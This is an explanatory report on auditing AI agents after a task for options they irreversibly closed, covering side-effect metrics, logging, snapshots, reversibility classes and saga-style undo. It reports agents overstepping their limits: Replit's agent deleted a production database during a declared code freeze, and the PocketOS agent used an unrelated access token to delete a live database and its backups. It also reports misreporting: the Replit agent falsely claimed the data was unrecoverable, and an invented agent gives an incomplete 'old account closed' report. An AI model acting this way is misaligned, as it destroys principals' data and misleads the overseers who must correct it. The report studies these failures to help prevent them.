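# Judging after the fact whether an AI agent closed off options its principals valued

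## What the test asks once an agent has finished its task

Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside software services or sending messages to other agents. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, such as a shopper who wants a train ticket or a bank with ten thousand employees.

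An option is something the principal could still bring about, if they chose to, with an amount of time, money or effort they would accept. Option closure is a change that makes an option impossible or greatly increases what it requires. Closure can be partial. If an agent deletes a file and a copy survives on a disk in another office, the principal can still read the file, but someone has to spend an afternoon retrieving it. Whether an option remains also depends on the principal, since some firms could not spare the afternoon.

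This report uses "option audit" to mean a review, done after an agent has acted, of which options it closed and whether it had good reason to close them. The method borrows from four fields, none of which supplies the whole test: AI safety research on side effects, the economics of irreversible decisions, the law on acting in another person's name, and the engineering of backups and recovery.

### Finished tasks, lost options

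A completed task is weak evidence that the principal is better off. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents ordinary programming tasks and checked each result for whether the agent had done the job and for a particular kind of damage. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and renumbers all the lines, and that people can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent meets that last requirement by emptying the source file. The merged file is correct, but the user never asked for the source file to be changed.

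Chen and colleagues call this "harmful success". The agents they tested, among them GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Opus-5, completed 95% of the tasks on average but only 37% without the damage in question. To build the test, the researchers had one model reword ordinary tasks, up to five times each, until another agent both finished the job and did the damage. From 1,046 such tasks they kept the 150 that scored best for quality. The 37% is therefore a poor guide to everyday work, because every task in the test had already led an agent to do the damage at least once, though those earlier agents used weaker models than the ones tested later.

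*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reviews 16,586 problem reports from ordinary use of AI coding tools, posted on the code-hosting site GitHub, and confirms 547 as safety failures. In one, a developer had asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, duplicated services that already existed and gave no warning. It appeared to have done the job, but six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400 for a setup that should have cost roughly $30.

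Al Hasan and Biswas put that bill in the top class of their severity scale, for immediate and irreversible harm, alongside the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code. "Irreversible" is a stretch, since a refund would have undone most of the harm. Of the 547 failures in their data, 170 involved lost data. The reports came from people who had something to complain about, so they are evidence of what kinds of loss occur but not of how often.

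Neither study counts closed options. An agent that weakens a system's access controls does harm by the standard of Chen and colleagues, yet the user may have exactly as many choices as before. The two studies do establish that someone has to inspect the state the agent left behind. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), a test of personal assistants, routinely grades the final state of every simulated business and mailbox as well as what the agent said. An option audit begins with the same inspection and then has to separate the changes the principal asked for from the rest.

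### The vase and the omelette

Two examples in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) show what the sorting involves. In the first, an agent has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, but taking the shortest path would break a vase. In the second, the agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs.

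An agent that breaks a vase in its path and an agent that breaks eggs to make an omelette both do something irreversible. The first could have walked round the vase in slightly more time, but the second couldn't have made the omelette without breaking eggs. Krakovna and colleagues want a criterion that discourages breaking the vase but permits breaking the eggs. They point out that a flat ban on making the starting state unreachable would rule out the omelette even if someone wanted it.

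So an irreversible action is not a fault in itself. The reviewer has to find out whether the agent could have done the task without closing off the option, and how much harder that would have been. In the vase example, the detour takes almost no extra effort, so the answer is easy. Real detours take more, and many real closures fall between the two examples, as when the task required breaking a few eggs and the agent broke the whole box.

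Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes by how far someone can undo them. The top class is for irreversible actions, which an agent may not take on its own initiative but a principal may explicitly authorise. They also warn that an action in a low class is not necessarily harmless, because it may do serious damage before someone puts it right.

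### An invented case

In a fictional case, a firm tells an agent to move its newsletter and customer list to a new provider by Friday, on a budget of $10,000. The agent finishes on Thursday, having spent $9,600. Of this, $2,400 went on the migration and $7,200 on prepaying for 24 months of the new provider's service at $300 a month. A monthly plan at $400 was available.

The agent also emails 4,000 customers to announce the move and apologise for "past data problems". Then it closes the firm's account with the old provider without copying the five years of reader-engagement history stored there (what each reader opened and clicked on). The old provider purges closed accounts after 30 days. In its report to the firm, the agent writes only "old account closed" about this. Six months later, the firm wants the history.

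The agent did well by the terms of its instruction, finishing a day early and $400 under budget. But the firm has paid for two years with a provider it has barely tried, 4,000 people have read an apology the firm may never have wanted to make, and the engagement history is probably gone.

Of these losses, the $2,400 looks unavoidable, like the eggs, since a firm can hardly migrate without paying for the migration. The history looks more like the vase, because an export before the closure might have saved it, if the old provider offered one. The closure of the account is harder to classify. Moving out of an account may well include closing it, and a firm might be annoyed at having to ask for that separately. The firm could perhaps have recovered its data in the month between the closure and the purge, but the report gave no one a reason to try.

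### Why ask afterwards

The best time to ask about an irreversible action is before the agent takes it, but at that point people have only forecasts. Once the work is over, a reviewer can read the email that went out, look up the terms of the prepaid plan and ask the old provider whether the purge took place.

A later review can also trace the consequences of a loss. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should hold back, notes that an early irreversible step in a long piece of work limits the corrections anyone can make afterwards. The harm from a wrong step then includes everything that follows from it. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its goal badly. The equipment stays broken even if the designers correct the goal the same day.

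The findings can guide several decisions, which need different amounts of proof. Blame requires some evidence that the agent, or whoever deployed it, should have acted differently. Changing permissions requires much less. The firm could decide that no agent may close an account without asking, even if this agent behaved reasonably. Developers could also use the case in training, so that later agents export before closing.

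A reviewer who asks after the task is finished knows that the firm came to want the history, and hindsight makes the loss look more foreseeable than it was. The reviewer may also have little evidence. According to *Designing for Doubt*, agents that press on typically do so silently and leave no record of what they did not know or what they assumed. In the newsletter case, "old account closed" does not show whether the agent had looked at what the account contained. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes the general problem as whether people can reconstruct what an agent system did, check it against policy and attribute it to a responsible component, and argues that nobody can answer this with confidence for most systems now in use.

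### From training penalty to audit

Two measures from AI safety come close to what a reviewer needs. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, is the average reduction in how easily an agent can reach each possible state of its surroundings when the actual outcome is compared with a baseline. Attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from a given state if it acted optimally.

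Both belong to a mathematical model of decisions called the Markov decision process. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In the newsletter case, it includes which accounts exist, what data each one holds, how much money is left, and what the customers have read. An action, such as closing an account, changes the state, and the result sometimes depends partly on chance. A reward is a number that scores a step, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in any given state.

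The discount factor, usually a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of waiting. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full amount, compared with about 96% at 0.996, Turner and colleagues' default. A low discount factor makes distant possibilities count for almost nothing, which matters a lot if the firm only misses its history after six months. The value function gives the expected total discounted reward from each state onwards under a given policy. For questions about options, the relevant policy is the best one available.

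Reachability is a value function whose reward is 1 for arriving at a particular state and 0 otherwise. On Thursday morning, the firm was perhaps a few steps from a state in which its history was safely stored elsewhere. After the purge, no policy could reach that state unless another copy survived. Attainable utility measures how well the firm could achieve a given goal. Without the history, it could still try to win back readers who had stopped opening the newsletter, but less effectively.

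The researchers meant both measures as penalties during reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. At each step the program receives its reward for the task minus a multiple of the penalty. With practice (6,000 runs in one experiment by Turner and colleagues), it learns a policy that scores well on the two combined. The multiple sets how much the program weighs leaving things as they were against getting the task done. A sensible multiple is large enough that saving a few seconds does not justify the walker breaking the vase, but small enough that making an omelette justifies breaking the eggs.

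Using such a measure on finished work requires adapting it, most obviously in whose options count. The original measures track what the *agent* can still reach or achieve, and the agent in the newsletter case lost nothing when the history disappeared. Gains also need different treatment. Turner and colleagues penalise gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses, because an agent that avoids a shutdown gains abilities and should be penalised for it. That reason doesn't apply when a principal gains an option.

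Judging a finished task also requires a higher standard of proof. A training penalty can be badly wrong about single cases and still succeed if agents behave better on the whole, but a firm that blames an agent's developer for one loss needs to be right about that loss. The reviewer also has to rely on invoices, logs and people's recollections, without the list of states and the simulator available in training. If developers then feed the verdict back into training, it becomes a reward signal again, and they have to worry about what it teaches agents to do.

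Scoring runs after they end has a small precedent. Turner and colleagues tested their agents on gridworlds, which are small grids of squares, each with one tempting side effect, and recorded a score that the agent never saw. Completing the task earned 1 point and causing the side effect cost 2, so an agent that did both scored −1, lower than an agent that did nothing. But the researchers had built the gridworlds and knew in advance which side effect to look for. Nobody had told the firm or its agent that the engagement history was the thing to protect.

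Recent work focuses on people's options but doesn't use them to audit an agent's finished work. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines reachability and attainable utility to measure which goals humans can still attain, and uses this measure as an objective for designing AI systems. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses people's range of choices to train a language-model assistant. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) is closer to such an audit because it uses records of what agents did, but it estimates the agent's own influence over its surroundings.

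Eight searches of preprints and the wider web found no published audit that applies reachability or attainable utility to the logs of real agents, though some company may have an unpublished one. Waghmare and Sufi reviewed 2,158 recorded benchmark runs to see where an approval rule would have paused the agent, but they did not try to judge what anyone had lost.

In the study of real logs closest to this test, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions that agents had taken through the company's public interface. About 0.8% of them, or some 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though a few of these may have been simulations. The larger limitation is that Claude classified each action in isolation. For example, closing an account is harmful only if its data hasn't been exported, and nobody can tell whether it was from the closing alone.

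### The questions in order

For the newsletter case, or any other, a reviewer can work through the audit as follows.

1. What did the agent do, what did it know at the time, and which records show it?
2. Which of the effects can somebody still undo or make good, at what cost and by what date?
3. With what other course of events should the reviewer compare the outcome?
4. How far did the principal's options shrink against that comparison?
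5. Which of the closures did the task authorise, in so many words or by reasonable implication?
6. How much weight should an option carry if neither the principal nor the agent had thought of it when the agent acted?
7. Would the decision have looked sound to someone who did not yet know how things turned out?
8. Given all this, did the agent have sufficient reason to close what it closed, and who should now do what about it?

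## Keeping records from which lost options can be reconstructed

A reviewer can find out what the agent did and what it knew only if someone set up record-keeping before the work began. Four kinds of records are useful. An action log lists, in order, every call the agent made to a tool or an outside service. A reasoning trace is the text the model wrote between those calls while working out what to do next. A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment, which people can use to rebuild that state. An agent checkpoint is a snapshot plus the agent's working context, which is the instructions, messages and results available to it at the time.

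In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) describe an agent's run as a stream of four types of event: actions, reasoning, observations from the environment, and revisions the user sends while the agent is working. The revisions are easy to overlook. If the newsletter firm had written "leave the old account open for now" on Wednesday, the closure would look routine in a log without that message.

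*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes saving a checkpoint before each action so that an agent can go back after a mistake. A reviewer can use the same checkpoint to see what information the agent had when it acted.

| Record | What it holds | Audit question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Each call with its arguments, time and result | What did the agent do, and in what order? | What the affected system contained beforehand |
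| Reasoning trace | The text the model wrote between calls | Had the agent come across the thing it later destroyed? | Whether the text really explains the action |
| Snapshot | Files, database or whole machine at one moment | What existed before the call and is missing now? | Who changed it, and why |
| Agent checkpoint | A snapshot plus the agent's context at that moment | What could the agent have known and done at that point? | Effects on people and systems outside the snapshot |

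### The agent's own account

Asking the agent is a poor substitute for these records, as an incident in July 2025 shows. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application on Replit, a platform where people develop software by instructing an AI agent. The agent deleted his live production database even though he had declared a freeze on changes, with eleven separate warnings in capital letters. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

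The agent then told Lemkin that the data was beyond recovery, that Replit's rollback did not cover databases, and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin described the exchange in posts of 18 July, which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces. He added: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025) quotes Replit's quick-start documentation, which stated that a rollback also reverts database changes. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said the company had backups and a one-click restore. The accounts agree that the data was recovered but differ on who recovered it. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while an article quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando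 la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but it also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so the agent may not have known the answer. Whether it fabricated the answer or guessed matters for blame, but either way its statement was no help in finding out whether the data still existed, because a language model can produce a confident answer about a backup without having looked for one.

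The statement is still good evidence of what the agent told its principal. SaaStr writes that the false information nearly prevented the recovery. Wrongly calling an option impossible can close it in practice by persuading people not to try it, so a reviewer should keep the agent's messages even when they don't believe them. In the newsletter case, "old account closed" may have had a similar effect by leaving something out.

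A reasoning trace is somewhat stronger evidence, because the model wrote it before anyone complained. If the trace mentions the engagement history, the agent had almost certainly come across it. Leaving the history out is only weak evidence that the agent hadn't seen it, since models don't necessarily write down everything that affects their next action.

Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, says a rollback reverts the AI conversation context as well as the database. Restoring the data could therefore deprive reviewers of the conversation in which the agent called restoration impossible. It is safer to copy the log elsewhere before restoring anything.

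### A sufficient record of one destructive call

The record should include calls like the newsletter agent's call to close the old account. The software that carries calls from the agent to the provider should write the record, and the agent should not be able to edit it. Otherwise, the reviewer again has to rely on the agent's own description of what it did.

The record begins with the exact wording of the instruction the agent was given, along with any later changes and when each was made. "Move our newsletter and customer list" and "move everything and shut the old account" authorise different things, and a summary could easily lose the difference.

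The record should also include the arguments, the exact values the agent passed with the call. For an account closure, these include the account number and any setting that decides what happens to the data. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) propose that each event also carry an identifier that marks a repeated call as the same operation. A reviewer can then tell a retry after a crash from a second decision.

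The record should also include the identity the agent acted under and the permissions that identity had. If the agent used the office manager's password, the provider's log will show the office manager closing the account. Permissions also change, so Ding and colleagues propose numbering each version. The reviewer can then check the closure against the permissions that applied when the call ran, which may differ from those that applied when the agent planned it.

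Before the call goes out, the software saves the prior state and confirms that the copy works by opening it, counting the entries and comparing them with the original. This check has to come before the call because a backup job can report success after writing an empty file. The copy should also be stored where the agent's credentials can't delete it. If the software can't copy the state, it can at least save an inventory of what is there, with sizes and dates.

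To record the result, the software should save the provider's actual response and then check the account again, since a call can succeed without the caller finding out. AI Engineer (2025), which runs conferences for software developers, describes a program that charges a customer and then fails to send the receipt. When the program restarts, it can read the saved result of the charge and send only the receipt. But if the payment went through and the record of it was lost, the program cannot establish from its own history that it charged the customer only once. The record should therefore allow "unknown" as a result, so that the reviewer knows to check with the provider.

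The software then lists the outside parties the call reached and what each received. The closure reached the old provider, and the apology reached 4,000 customers. The record should include the text of the apology. A copy of the firm's own systems cannot reproduce these effects.

Finally, the record needs a retention period. It should include the date of the old provider's purge, since that is the deadline for acting, but the record itself has to be kept much longer because the firm didn't miss its history for six months.

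### Snapshots, branches and second runs

On systems the firm controls, a technique called copy-on-write makes it practical to save a snapshot before every destructive call. The storage system records which disk blocks make up the current state and protects them, without copying any data. When a program later changes something, the system writes the new version to a fresh block and leaves the old one alone. If a database occupies 100 gigabytes and the agent then overwrites 2, the snapshot takes up about 2 gigabytes of extra space. The snapshot and the live data share all the other blocks, however, so a disk failure destroys both. Protecting against that requires a full copy elsewhere.

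A database branch uses the same mechanism to create a second version that programs can also write to. Both versions start from the same blocks, and changes to one do not affect the other. *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, by Brewster and Chávez, describes such a system at Replit, with instant file system copies, versioned databases and isolated spaces where agents can experiment.

Branching the database alone may not capture everything an agent changes. *StateFork* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, gives the example of an agent debugging a web application. The agent clones the code and, within a few steps, has changed both the database tables and the wider computing environment. DAPLab has released two open-source programs that can branch and restore the whole environment mid-task.

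Restoring a checkpoint can also mislead a reviewer. In the system that Yu and colleagues describe, a rollback returns both the environment and the agent's context to the chosen point and removes the abandoned steps from the active history, though the agent keeps some general lessons in a separate memory. If one of those steps sent an email to a customer, the customer still has it, but the agent's current context no longer shows that it was sent. Zhai and colleagues similarly note that an agent can always roll back its own context but can only partly roll back the outside world. The action log therefore has to be stored outside the checkpoint so that a rollback cannot delete entries from it.

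With a checkpoint and a log, a reviewer can replay the agent's run or rerun it. In a replay, the software feeds the recorded results back in their original order and reconstructs what happened. In a rerun, the reviewer restores the checkpoint in an isolated copy and lets the model decide afresh, to see what else the agent might have done. The reviewer can also change one thing, for example by telling the agent not to close the account. The reviewer must separately decide which alternative course of events to compare with what happened.

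Models vary between runs, so a single rerun proves little. If a reviewer restarts the newsletter agent twenty times from just before the closure, and it exports the history first in fourteen of those runs, the best estimate of how often it would do so is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 48% to 85%. That result would show that exporting first was well within the agent's abilities, but not what the agent would have done that Thursday. The reruns also require the same version of the model with the same settings, and the developer may have withdrawn that version by the time the firm complains.

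Outside systems are harder to reproduce because they may have changed since the original run. The old account no longer exists, so the reviewer needs a stand-in that answers the agent's calls from the log. But the log contains answers only to the calls the agent made in the original run. If the agent requests an export in the rerun, the stand-in has no recorded answer to return, and the reviewer has to guess whether the old provider offered exports, which is the fact the comparison depends on.

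A rerun must also be cut off from live services. Ding and colleagues describe research on agents that resume from a checkpoint and word their requests slightly differently the second time. The receiving service treats the reworded request as new, so the agent may pay a bill twice or reuse a permission it has already used up. The remedy in that research is to record irreversible effects and play back the recorded result instead of sending the request again.

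### How rarely agents can roll back

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works relevant to "always-on" agents, whose behaviour depends on information they have kept from earlier tasks. Of these works, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, and only 27, about 6%, expose a rollback mechanism. The team searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so the gap is unlikely to be due to their overlooking that literature.

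The 27 works cover three different operations:

- Internal-state rollback reverts something in the agent's own store, such as a fact it saved by mistake.
- Workflow rollback makes up for the completed steps of a task that stopped halfway.
- External-effect rollback undoes a change the agent has already made in the world, such as a payment or a deletion.

The newsletter firm needs external-effect rollback, the hardest kind. Ding and colleagues say it is rarer than the total of 27 suggests. Correcting the agent's memory of the old account would not help the firm.

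The figure of 27 is uncertain. When a second person independently classified 236 of the works, at least one coder marked 19 as involving rollback, but both agreed on only 11. Even if the true number were twice as high, retrieval would still be far more common. More worrying for anyone who relies on these mechanisms, the survey found no work that reports how often recovery succeeds after stored information becomes faulty, or what resources it requires.

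The survey counts research and leaves out products such as Replit, which had a working rollback even though its own agent denied it. Ding and colleagues also looked at the public documentation of several commercial assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude Code. Users can generally inspect or delete what an assistant remembers, but the documentation rarely describes a way to trace and reverse an external action that a memory influenced.

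### Legal duties and private data

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, which include those used for hiring and credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly data-protection law, can set a different period.

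These duties do not apply yet. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

An agent that moves a newsletter would probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. If it were high-risk, the firm could lawfully delete the log after six months, about when it first asked for the history. Article 12 also doesn't require a copy of what existed before a destructive call. Anyone who wants to audit lost options will therefore have to keep more records than the Act requires.

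Keeping more complete records also means keeping more private data. A full copy of the old account would hold every reader's engagement history, and the log of the apology would hold 4,000 addresses. If a reader asks the firm to delete their data, the firm has to find it in every copy. Ding and colleagues list raw logs, summaries and cached prompts among the places where a supposedly deleted fact can survive. Some designs make logs append-only so that nobody can tamper with past entries, but this also prevents the firm from deleting a reader's data on request.

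A workable compromise is to store the record of the event separately from its contents. The permanent log can hold the time of the call, the permissions, the number of entries and a digital fingerprint of the saved copy, a short code that changes if the copy changes. The copy itself goes into encrypted storage with an expiry date, when the firm destroys the key to make it unreadable. Once the key is gone, a reviewer can still prove that 4,000 customers received an email, or check whether a copy found elsewhere is genuine. But nobody can rebuild the history from a fingerprint, so the firm has to decide how long it might want the contents.

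### The thirty days after the closure

The firm could not have taken a snapshot of the old provider's servers, because it doesn't control them. But an inventory of the account, made just before the closure, would have been enough to reveal the problem, even if nobody had foreseen that the engagement history would be valuable. Comparing the inventory with the new account would have shown that the newsletter and the customer list were there but the engagement history was missing.

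The other records would have helped less. The action log would have shown that the history wasn't exported before the closure, but only a reader who knew the history existed would have noticed that. The provider's response to the closure might have included the purge date, which gives the deadline but doesn't show what was lost. A checkpoint could have shown whether the agent had ever opened the history page, which matters more for blame than for recovery.

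Somebody also had to read the inventory in time to recover the data. If the software had sent the firm the unmatched item and the purge date on Thursday, the firm would have had 30 days to ask the old provider for its data. If nobody had read the inventory until the firm noticed six months later that the history was missing, it would only have confirmed what was gone.

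## Finding out what can still be undone

Once a reviewer knows what the agent changed, they should ask whether anyone can still change it back, and by what date. They should ask this before discussing blame, because a remedy can expire during that discussion.

Restoration means returning something exactly to its earlier state, as when someone copies a deleted file back from a backup. Compensation is a further action that makes up for an effect without erasing it. If an agent books the wrong flight and the traveller cancels it for a fee, the traveller has still lost the fee. After compensation, someone has to judge whether the result is good enough, which isn't necessary after restoration.

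Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration, all of which have to hold:

- Someone recorded the prior state in full, in a version history the principal can reach or in a copy made before the call.
- The principal can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An action log that contains the full text of a deleted page meets the condition about recording, but the principal may still lack permission to edit the website. The condition about outsiders is stricter than the everyday meaning of "undone". If an agent publishes the wrong prices and the firm corrects them an hour later, the page is back to how it was, but a customer may already have ordered at the wrong price.

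Zhai and colleagues prove that compensation always has a cost, which no planner can avoid once the agent has acted. The proof takes only a few lines because they define a compensable action as one without an exact inverse and assume that making up for it has a cost above zero. Their practical advice is more useful than the proof. The cost depends on the tools, so people can reduce it by adding cancellation functions or leaving irreversible steps until late. The newsletter firm, for example, could have kept the old account open for a month after the move.

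Going back also wastes good work. Zhai and colleagues measure the burden of a reversal as the compensation plus the completed steps the agent has to abandon. They conclude that an agent should go back only as far as the earliest action that conflicts with what the user now wants. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, agents that followed this rule did about as well as agents that started over, and discarded roughly one-fifteenth as many steps. Likewise, the newsletter firm has no reason to undo the whole migration to get its history back.

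### Five classes of action

These distinctions underlie Waghmare and Sufi's five classes, each of which has a default rule for what an agent may do unsupervised.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | The principal writes back a recorded state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
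| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches a state the principal accepts as equivalent, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort; the class also covers changes to access, passwords, availability and physical things | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing works, as with disclosure or the destruction of the only copy | Never act alone |

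A call with several effects takes the class of its most severe effect, and an unrecognised call counts as R4. An operator can move some calls down to R1 by saving the prior state first, as long as the software confirms the copy before the call goes ahead, but a backup can't lower the class of a disclosure.

The difference between R1 and R2 can be very small. In one trial, Waghmare and Sufi created a table with automatic numbering in SQLite, a small database program, and then deleted it. SQLite left behind the empty internal table it uses to track the numbering. Few people would care, but the database was no longer exactly as before, so creating such a table is R2.

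The classes describe what will happen if a call works as requested, because they are meant to help decide whether to let the agent make it. A reviewer working afterwards can check the assumptions behind them. For example, if the plan relied on a backup, the reviewer can try to open it.

Waghmare and Sufi applied these classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. They rated 333 tools as R0. Of the other 203, they put 115 (57%) in R4, 31 in R1 and 18 in R2. If the labels are right, most of the tools in the sample that change anything can do something that can't be undone.

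That figure counts tools, and agents use some tools far more than others. An agent may read a hundred files for every one it deletes. In Anthropic's study of actual agent actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a job of 200 actions would contain one or two such actions on average, though they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work. Neither figure measures the chance that a particular task will close an option the principal values, because many irreversible actions are what the principal asked for.

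The labels are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI assistance, and Sufi then rated 148 tools, approving most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. Sufi's ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were more severe for 67, and were milder for six. In their preprint, Waghmare and Sufi accordingly do not present this result as independent agreement.

Most of the disagreement was over tools that the draft called restorable (R1). The reviewer looked at all 31 and kept one in R1, moving 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. By contrast, 30 of the 34 R4 tools in the sample stayed in R4. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about who might have seen a change and who can reverse it. So if a vendor calls an action reversible, a reviewer should ask who can reverse it and whether anyone outside has already relied on it.

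The hints that tool makers attach to their own products are not enough to establish what can be undone. Under the Model Context Protocol, a maker can use hints to mark a tool as read-only or destructive, among other things, but not to show that a refund or cancellation is available. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into their own classes, 118 of the results differed from the draft labels.

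### When undoing erases later work

By the time anyone reverses an agent's mistake, other people may have built on the result. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a text file that an agent had edited and a colleague had then edited. In every case, restoring a snapshot of the whole file removed both the agent's edit and the colleague's.

A more cautious method restored the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since the agent did. It preserved the colleague's work, but left the agent's edit in place for a person to deal with. A third method compared the saved original, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when both had changed the same line.

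In the trials with databases and version control, trying to undo the agent's action also reversed someone else's later change. In SQLite, the agent created a table and someone else added a row. Deleting the table restored the database exactly to its starting state, but also deleted the new row. In Git, which stores successive versions of a project, the usual undo command steps back one version. After a colleague had saved a further version, the command removed that version from the project's main line and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on the disk.

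The researchers chose these small trials on test files to probe particular claims about recovery, so the results show that such losses can happen but not how common they are. In an audit, "we put everything back" is therefore an incomplete answer. A reviewer should compare the restored state with the starting state and separately check that later work survived.

Waghmare and Sufi also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab brought back text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A box with formatting tools came back empty in all three. If the web page had saved a local copy after every change, the text always came back. The browsers differed in their settings and in how the researchers controlled them, so the trial doesn't show that one browser is safer than another. But a reviewer can't tell from a log entry reading "closed tab" whether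 anything was lost, so someone has to try to get the text back.

### From sagas to undo agents

Databases had a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. A transaction is a group of changes that a database cancels together if any one of them fails. Until the transaction finishes, other users generally have to wait for the records it is using. That works for a transfer that takes a fraction of a second but not for a job that takes hours.

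In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long job into short transactions that take effect immediately, each with a compensating transaction. If a job completes three steps and fails on the fourth, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. The job therefore ends with either all its steps done or every completed step compensated.

The compensation should reverse only the step's own effect rather than write back the old values, because other people may have used the results in the meantime. Suppose a step reserves one of 40 free seats on a flight, and other passengers then reserve five more. Cancelling the first reservation should raise the number of free seats from 34 to 35. Writing back the old figure of 40 would put the other passengers' five seats back on sale.

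The newsletter migration could have been structured as a saga, with a compensating action for each step. The compensating actions are to delete the copy of the customer list, send a correction to the apology, and ask the provider to reopen the old account. The last of these is possible for only 30 days, so a list of undo steps should include expiry dates.

Recent systems use language models to build such lists. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system and describes two others. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) has a compensating action ready for each step when the workflow is first put together, and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. A language model generates the recovery logic, so a mistake in it may stay hidden until someone needs it.

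STRATUS (2026), which repairs faults in cloud services, builds its undo sequence from the actions it took, not from its original plan. It works in limited batches and saves a checkpoint for each. A separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions, with the latest on top, and reverses a batch if a severity score indicates that it made things worse. Such a stack helps only if each action has a working reverse.

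POLAR looks for the undo sequence before the agent acts. For every tool that changes something, a person first records whether another tool can reverse the change exactly, reverse it under some condition, or compensate for it with some loss. They also mark tools whose effects are irreversible or reach outside the system. When the agent proposes a call, the software checks the current state and searches this list for a way to undo the call.

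The software then gives each undo step a score from 0 to 1. For an exact inverse, the score is the person's confidence in it. For a compensation, the software multiplies that confidence by the share that would not be lost, so a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10% give 0.855. The sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and the software refuses the call if this score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

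Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, while the two stronger ones did worse. Scores on shop tasks mostly fell. A simplified version of SagaLLM's method beat the unguarded agent in seven of the 18.

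Even the airline gains may have little to do with working out what can be undone. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses. The airline's list had none, so the software refused almost every change, yet the score rose by 0.087 points, about as much as the 0.080 gained with the full system. At the shop, the tools the software blocked most were returns and exchanges, which are often what a customer wants.

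Kang and colleagues never ran the undo sequences, so the results don't show whether any of them would have worked. A list of inverses like POLAR's would still be a good place for a reviewer to start, provided they try the inverse, preferably on a copy, before reporting that an option is still open.

### PocketOS: deleted on Friday, recovered on Sunday

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident involving Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

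The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created it for managing web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to delete the live database with one call, which took nine seconds. The call also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026.

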